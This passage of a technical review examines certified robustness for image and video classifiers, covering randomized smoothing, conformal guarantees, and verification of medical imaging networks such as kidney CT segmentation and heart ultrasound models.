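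Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by finding the network that would be easiest to fool. This network divides the possible inputs into two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the clip by a distance d lowers this network's Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ. In the example, it falls from 1.28 to 0 at a distance of 0.32, where the vote is tied. Any other network that starts with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share of the votes. The proof therefore needs no information about the layers, and nobody can improve the formula without such information.

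The program cannot calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates p_A from the votes. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) follows Cohen and colleagues in using one batch of noisy copies to determine the likely winner and a second, independent batch to compute a lower limit on p_A at the chosen confidence. The program abstains if that limit is one half or less.

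The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.95 with 100,000.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues report that the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time.

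A video network may tolerate more noise than an image network because it can combine frames. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene reduces independent noise to a quarter, so the network could tolerate a σ four times as large, which would make the radius four times as large too. But a disturbance that repeats in all 16 frames, such as dirt on the lens, is also four times as long as in one frame, so the additional frames would not help against it even in this favourable case.

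### Smoothing on action clips

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to video classifiers on UCF-101, the collection of human actions. The method cuts each clip into overlapping shorter clips and adds noise to each. The network scores all the short clips, and the method combines the scores by taking their average or their maximum. The class with the highest combined score gets one vote. The method repeats this with new noise until it has enough votes to calculate a radius. Combining several short clips makes each vote more reliable, which raises p_A without retraining the network.

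It also multiplies the amount of computation. With 10 short clips and 10,000 votes, the network has to run 100,000 times for one video, which takes almost 17 minutes at 100 runs per second. The extra computation continues after verification, because the guarantee applies to the vote, and the finished system has to take a vote for every clip it classifies. A camera that needs one decision per second, with 1,000 votes and no short clips, would need 1,000 runs of the network per second.

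The certified radius can also be too large. The formula from Cohen and colleagues is valid if the noise is added once to the whole video. Joshi and colleagues apply it to the combined classifier, but their algorithm draws separate noise for each short clip. Suppose the network is linear and the combined classifier averages its outputs for four practically identical clips. Averaging four independent noises halves the noise, so the vote is as decisive as if the nearest error were twice as far away. The formula then gives a radius of 2 when a change of length 1 is enough to alter the answer. To be safe, the program would have to divide the radius by the square root of the largest number of clips that share a frame, or add the noise before cutting up the video.

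### What an attacker can choose

The main objection to conformal reachability is that an attacker does not pick clips at random. Coverage of 99.9% leaves up to 0.1% of the perturbation set uncovered, and that part may contain every counterexample. Even if a clip has only four small grey frames and each pixel changes by at most one brightness level, the number of uncovered clips can have 1,952 digits.

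Random samples can miss errors that an attacker would find at once. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5, the clip has 4,096 values, and raising any value by 1 lowers the lead by 0.01. With ε = 0.02, or about five brightness levels, an attacker can raise every value and lower the lead by 0.82, which changes the answer. In a random clip from the same ball, the changes mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by 0.007. The same cancellation happens at random points on STBP's ellipsoid. To cause an error, a random clip from the ball would have to change the lead by 68 standard deviations.

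Both the box around the average output and the convex hull of sampled outputs would therefore give the verdict "robust" here. The coverage statement would be correct, since practically every random clip keeps its label. A linear surrogate that matched the network perfectly would show that the verdict is wrong, because its reachable set includes the output for the clip with every value raised. But the guarantee does not require the surrogate to be accurate at such extreme points, and with a less regular network it might not be.

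Coverage is more useful for natural disturbances, provided that the chosen distribution closely resembles them. If the program samples uniformly from a ball but the real noise reaches only half its radius, all the real clips lie in a smaller ball with 1/2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the volume, which could fall entirely within the uncovered 0.1%. A user who has measured a sensor's noise can avoid this problem by sampling from the measured distribution. The resulting guarantee has a stated probability of error, which the ellipsoid-sampling estimate in STBP lacks.

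The objection does not apply to the radius R from randomized smoothing, which covers every clip within that distance, including the worst one an attacker could construct. NNV's theory page draws the same distinction, and adds that conformal guarantees have the advantage of applying to the original network. Smoothing also involves a probability, but it comes from the noise that the program draws to estimate p_A. At 99.9% confidence, there is at most a 0.1% chance that this noise makes the estimate, and therefore the radius, too high. Choosing a different clip within the radius does not raise that chance, because the program has already drawn the noise around the original clip.

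The radius assumes an infinite number of votes on the altered clip, but a real system can only take a finite number. In the example with R = 0.32, an attacker who moves the clip by 0.30 can reduce the winning class's share of the votes from 90% to about 53%. With 1,000 votes, the split would be roughly 533 to 467, which is too close to name a winner at 99.9% confidence. A smoothed classifier that follows the procedure of Cohen and colleagues would then usually abstain, so the attacker could stop the system from answering but could not easily make it give a wrong answer.

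## What has been verified in medical imaging, and how far is it from medical video?

Researchers have applied formal verification to networks that classify MRI images and cubes of rat brain tissue, and to networks that outline kidneys in small CT scans. The perturbation sets were narrow, allowing either very small changes or very few free variables. None of this work covers medical video, where a typical network takes many more input values than any clip or scan in these tests contains.

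### What scanners do to brightness

An MRI scanner's coils pick up signals from some parts of the body more strongly than from others, so the same tissue can look brighter on one side of a scan than on the other. Radiologists call this smooth, multiplicative change a bias field. Let u, v and w be a voxel's position along the three axes, each running from −1 at one edge of the scan to 1 at the other. A simple bias field turns the voxel's value x into

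x × (1 + α₁u + α₂v + α₃w)

For a given scan, x is a known number, so the new value is linear in the three coefficients and a star set can represent the field exactly. The anchor is the scan itself, and each generator is the scan multiplied by the position along one axis. Adding a constant and the squares and products of the positions gives a more flexible field with ten generators. For a scan of 64 by 64 by 64 voxels, these ten generators take about 10 MB, compared with 275 GB for the generators of an L-infinity ball.

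NNV's medical tutorial handles bias fields less efficiently. VeriVITAL describes them there as smooth and multiplicative, but the code multiplies the image by the lowest and highest field values at each pixel, then lets each pixel vary independently between the two results. This set contains every permitted bias field, so a proof for it is still sound, but it also contains checkerboard patterns that no coil could produce.

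The extra patterns most affect neurons that detect edges by subtracting neighbouring values. Suppose a field changes steadily along a row of 64 voxels, by up to 10% at the ends, and two neighbours near one end both have the value 0.5. The smooth field can make them differ by at most 0.0016. If each voxel can vary independently within its limits, they can differ by almost 0.1, about 60 times as much.

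Gamma correction changes contrast by raising each brightness value to a power γ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and γ from 0.8 to 1.25, a value of 0.25 can become anything from 0.18 to 0.33. The tutorial again gives each pixel its own interval, although γ alone controls them all. One generator cannot represent this change exactly, because each pixel's brightness follows a curve as γ changes. But a verifier could divide the range of γ into 45 steps of 0.01. Within a step, the curve differs from a straight line by only about 0.00001, so one generator and a tiny allowance for each pixel would be enough.

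Sensor noise varies independently from voxel to voxel, so the L-infinity ball suits it better. Choosing ε is difficult because Gaussian noise has no largest value. In a scan of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels, noise exceeds three standard deviations at about 88 voxels on average, so a ball of that size almost never contains the real scan. A ball with an ε of 4.8 standard deviations would contain it about 95% of the time.

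### Classifiers for single images

The largest networks in this area come from work on bias fields. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), from Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich, presents the tool VeriNetBF. Like Brückner and Lomuscio's blur method, it builds the bias field into the network and divides the input ranges when the bounds are too loose. It could analyse classifiers with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU neurons. The researchers trained their networks on two collections of photographs and on fastMRI, a collection of MRI scans from New York University.

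These figures give the size of network the tool can process, but not how strong a bias field the MRI classifiers could withstand or on what share of images.

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam studied a simpler disturbance, which makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. They trained small classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, all 28 by 28 pixels. They then ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images for each combination of network and disturbance.

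Brightness shifts produced 106 counterexamples in 320 runs, while independent noise produced 39. Another set of totals in the paper differs by up to 15, but the pattern is the same. The contrast was greatest for a convolutional network that detects pneumonia, with 23 counterexamples for brightness and one for noise. When the shift could reach ten levels, or 4% of the brightness range, only 6 of 40 runs on this network ended in a proof.

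DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam find that a modest change in exposure can alter the diagnosis. They also conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise does, but their results don't support this because the shifts were mostly larger, at up to 5 or 10 levels compared with up to 1, 3 or 5 for noise. At equal size, noise must cause at least as many failures, because the allowed noise includes uniform brightness shifts. A verifier might still find more counterexamples for brightness, since it has only one variable to search.

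### Kidneys in CT scans

The most detailed medical result on three-dimensional data is for segmentation. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) verified a network that marks kidneys in CT scans. They trained it on 30 cases from the public KiTS collection, after reducing each scan to 32 by 32 by 32 voxels. The TensorStar they used for verification is much like NNV's VolumeStar.

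The network is a U-Net, a standard design for medical segmentation. It shrinks the scan to extract features and then enlarges the result to the scan's original size. Skip connections copy early results to later layers to restore fine detail. The shrinking and enlarging steps are linear apart from their ReLUs, so star sets can handle them in the usual way.

A skip connection joins two star sets that depend on the same coefficients. The verifier can keep the shared coefficients or give one of the sets new ones. For example, if both sets contain a value α between −1 and 1 and the next layer subtracts one set from the other, the result is always zero with shared coefficients but can be anywhere from −2 to 2 with new ones. Stuart and Duggirala chose new coefficients because this let them drop generators that contained only zeros, which saved computation but could loosen the bounds.

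They measured robustness by fragility, the number of voxels whose label can change divided by the number of kidney voxels. A fragility of 0.25 means that the affected voxels amount to a quarter of the kidney, although they may lie outside it. The table shows five tests on one scan, whose kidney takes up about 168 voxels.

| Change to the scan | Free variables | Labels certain to change | Undecided labels | Time |
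|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright voxel nearly black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 44 min |
| Six bright voxels nearly black | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 h 22 min |
| Fifty bright voxels nearly black | 50 | 41 | 1 | 35 h 20 min |
| Dark centre in one slice | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 h 1 min |
| Patch three voxels wide | 3 | 26 | 3 | 17 h 38 min |

An L-infinity ball contains the original scan, for which every voxel keeps its label, so no label could be certain to change. The column of labels certain to change is possible here because these perturbation sets leave the original scan out. In the "darkening" tests, for example, a voxel with an intensity of 200 moves to somewhere between 0 and 1. The tests therefore show what happens when bright voxels disappear, but provide little information about slight dimming.

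The dark centre simulates beam hardening, a distortion in CT. Tissue absorbs low-energy X-rays more than high-energy ones, which can make the middle of a scan look too dark. Stuart and Duggirala model this darkening with a single generator that equals 1 at the centre of the slice and falls smoothly to 0 at the edges. A bias field has the same structure, so this test shows that a star set representing a smooth field can be propagated through a three-dimensional network. Altering one slice also changed labels in several others along the third axis.

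The proof still took a lot of computation with only a single variable. The dark-centre test took 18 hours on the first scan, 83 on the second and 15 on the third, even though the drop in intensity could only vary between 50 and 51 levels. A wider version, with a drop of 50 to 150 levels across several slices, ran out of memory on a computer with 256 GB. Tests with patches five voxels wide did not finish within a week.

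Some of this running time looks avoidable. The software solves two linear programs for every neuron, or about 920,000 for the network's 460,000 ReLUs. In the 44-minute test, the final star set had only 18 generators, so at most 17 neurons could have been unstable. NNV's quick estimate would probably have identified most of the others as stable without a linear program. For disturbances with one variable, dividing that variable's range into short intervals, as Brückner and Lomuscio did for blur, might also be faster than adding a coefficient for every unstable neuron.

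Verifying full-size scans is much further off. Stuart and Duggirala aim to verify scans of 512 by 512 by 512 voxels, which they say requires a speed-up of at least a thousandfold. Such scans have 4,096 times as many voxels as the ones they tested. If verification time grew only in proportion to the number of voxels, the 44-minute test would take about four months.

Stuart and Duggirala also tried α,β-CROWN on their network without success, and its developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional input. Stuart and Duggirala add that VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, cannot link several voxels to a common variable, as beam hardening requires. The user can work around this by building the link into the network, as VeriNetBF does.

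### Lesions and lungs

Stuart and Duggirala incorrectly describe their work as the first on robustness verification for medical imaging. VeriNetBF had been applied to MRI classifiers four years earlier. A Vanderbilt project led by Taylor Johnson, whose laboratory develops NNV, had also claimed a first for segmentation before Stuart and Duggirala's work. In a November 2024 *FMitF* poster, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues report verifying networks that mark multiple-sclerosis lesions in 3D MRI.

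That task would be closer to clinical use than most of the others, since doctors follow the disease partly by counting and measuring lesions. But the poster gives no network size, number of scans, perturbation set or success rate, so we can conclude little more than that the group attempted the problem.

For lungs in chest X-rays, the evidence is the conformal guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues, which can miss a small share of altered images.

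### Synapses in a rat's brain

The brain scans in the STBP tests come from SynapseMNIST3D and are electron microscope images of tissue from an adult rat. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *MedMNIST v2*, three neuroscientists marked all the synapses on one neuron and labelled each as excitatory or inhibitory. Each volume is a cube about one thousandth of a millimetre wide, centred on a synapse that the network has to classify as one of these two types. Yang and colleagues warn that their collection is not intended for clinical use, because shrinking the images can remove signs of disease.

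Varghese and colleagues trained two networks on this task. The first, which takes 32 by 32 by 32 voxels, classified 129 of 177 volumes correctly (72.88%). The second, which takes 64 by 64 by 64 voxels, classified 257 of 352 correctly (73.01%). Their text attributes the 73.01% to the smaller size, but their tables do not. At ε = 0.0001, every method, including plain intervals, proved robustness for all the correctly classified volumes, so STBP had no advantage there. The next table gives certified accuracy for larger changes.

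| Method | Smaller network, ε = 0.001 | Smaller network, ε = 0.01 | Larger network, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 19.77% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.75% | 0% | 8.24% |
| STBP, whole volume | 72.88% | 1.12% | 0% |
| STBP, patches | 72.88% | 72.88% | 33.33% |

On the larger network, CROWN-IBP verified 29 volumes at ε = 0.001, while STBP verified volumes only when the changes were confined to patches. The 33.33% reported for patches cannot be right as it stands, because no whole number of volumes out of 352 gives that percentage.

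As with the driving network, the perfect scores at ε = 0.0001 may only mean that the network always predicts the larger class. Yang and colleagues don't report how many synapses there are of each type, but several clues suggest that the larger class makes up about 73% of the data.

One clue is that the two networks have almost the same accuracy, although they take different input sizes and were apparently tested on different data. The numbers 177 and 352 match the sizes of the dataset's validation and test sets. Yang and colleagues divided the data at random, so the larger class should make up a similar share of both sets, and a network that always predicts that class would score about the same on each.

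Another clue comes from the networks that Yang and colleagues trained for comparison. They report AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. One automatically designed model had an AUC of only 0.538 but an accuracy of 72.4%, which is hard to explain unless one class is much larger. Their best network reached an AUC of 0.851 and an accuracy of 79.5%, so the task can be learned to some extent.

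Yang and colleagues write that none of their datasets has a severe class imbalance, though they may not consider 73% severe. Without the accuracy for each type of synapse, the 73.01% is weak evidence that STBP can verify a useful medical network.

The assumption behind STBP also has less support in scans than in video. A disturbance that repeats in every slice forms a straight column through the tissue, but a bias field or a dark centre usually varies in all three directions.

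### The gap to medical video

None of these studies verifies a network for colonoscopy, heart ultrasound or surgical video. Varghese and colleagues mention no such result in their review of related work, although they present medical imaging as one of their main applications. VeriVITAL's medical tutorial covers only single slices and volumes. Such a result may exist elsewhere, but medical video has not become a standard test for verifiers.

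Heart ultrasound is probably the easiest medical video to start with, because the clips are short and small. EchoNet-Dynamic, a well-known Stanford network, estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Its input is 32 frames of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels. The recordings run at about 50 frames per second and the network uses every second frame, so a clip covers about 1.3 seconds.

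| Network | Input values | Changes covered by sound tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney segmentation | 32,768 | Up to 50 voxels, or one smooth field |
| Human actions | 92,160 | Every pixel, by 0.0001 |
| Synapses, larger network | 262,144 | Every voxel, by 0.0001 |
| Heart ultrasound | 1,204,224 | None |

The ultrasound clip has 13 times as many values as the human-action clips, and storing the generators of an L-infinity ball around it in dense form would take 5.8 TB. The network is also far larger, with about 31 million parameters and, counting from its published design, more than 100 million ReLU neurons. That is over 200 times as many neurons as in the kidney network and over 15 times as many as in the largest network that VeriNetBF analysed.

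A star set can describe some ultrasound disturbances with few variables. Scanners display roughly the logarithm of the echo strength, so turning up the gain adds about the same amount to every grey value. This is the common brightness change described earlier, which needs one generator for the whole clip. Many machines also have about eight sliders that adjust the gain at different depths. With one generator for each slider, the whole set would take 39 MB.

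The number of neurons would remain a problem. If the time per neuron were the same as in the fastest dark-centre test on kidneys, verifying one ultrasound clip would take over four months. A search that only runs the network, such as GeoRobust or H²V, might work better for one or two gain settings, though H²V is sound only under certain conditions.

Networks for colonoscopy and surgical video are harder to verify. A high-definition colonoscope produces frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so a single colour frame has over 6 million values before the software shrinks it. Bubbles, glare and stool can hide a growth completely, and a proof that covers only small pixel changes doesn't cover these cases. A network that follows the stages of an hour-long operation at one frame per second has to process 3,600 frames. These networks often use recurrent layers or attention, and existing proofs for both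 cover only very small cases.

### A property that clinicians could use

A cardiologist would probably want a limit on how much a measurement can change. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber, the left ventricle, pumps out with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 ml when full and 54 ml after contracting, the ejection fraction is 55%. A useful property would be that no permitted change to the clip moves the estimate by more than five percentage points:

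|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 5 for every x′ in the perturbation set

For a network that outputs the ejection fraction directly, a star set needs only two linear programs to check this, one for the highest estimate and one for the lowest. Checking this is also more informative than checking that a predicted class stays the same. Doctors often consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction is 35% or lower. A harmless change of 0.2 points could move a patient at 35.1% across that threshold, while an error of 15 points would leave a patient at 55% on the same side of it.

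Some programs outline the chamber and calculate the ejection fraction from the two volumes. A verifier can often avoid the division this adds, because an ejection fraction of at least 50% means that the full volume is at least twice the contracted volume, which is a linear condition. For example, altered clips might give a full volume of 110 to 130 ml and a contracted volume of 49.5 to 58.5 ml. If the verifier treats the two ranges as independent, the ejection fraction could be as low as 47%, and the verdict is "unknown". If the two volumes always rise and fall in proportion, the ejection fraction stays at 55%, and a verifier that records this link in a star set can prove the condition.

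Such a proof bounds only the effect of the disturbance. It would not reduce the existing difference between EchoNet-Dynamic's estimates and those of human experts, which is about four percentage points on average.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for tests. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers test performance on data independent of the training data, report results for relevant groups of patients, and show that the device works across the clinical sites and equipment where doctors will use it. It also lists security risks to consider, including inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive the model. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and, where appropriate, to have protection against adversarial examples. Neither document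 requires formal proof.

A manufacturer could still use a proof to support a specific claim, such as that no gain setting within a stated range changes the ejection fraction by more than five points. The proof could not replace tests at other hospitals. Stuart and Duggirala cite a study in which a network trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays performed much worse on another's. Hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment and the way staff take the images, and nobody has defined a perturbation set that covers all these differences.
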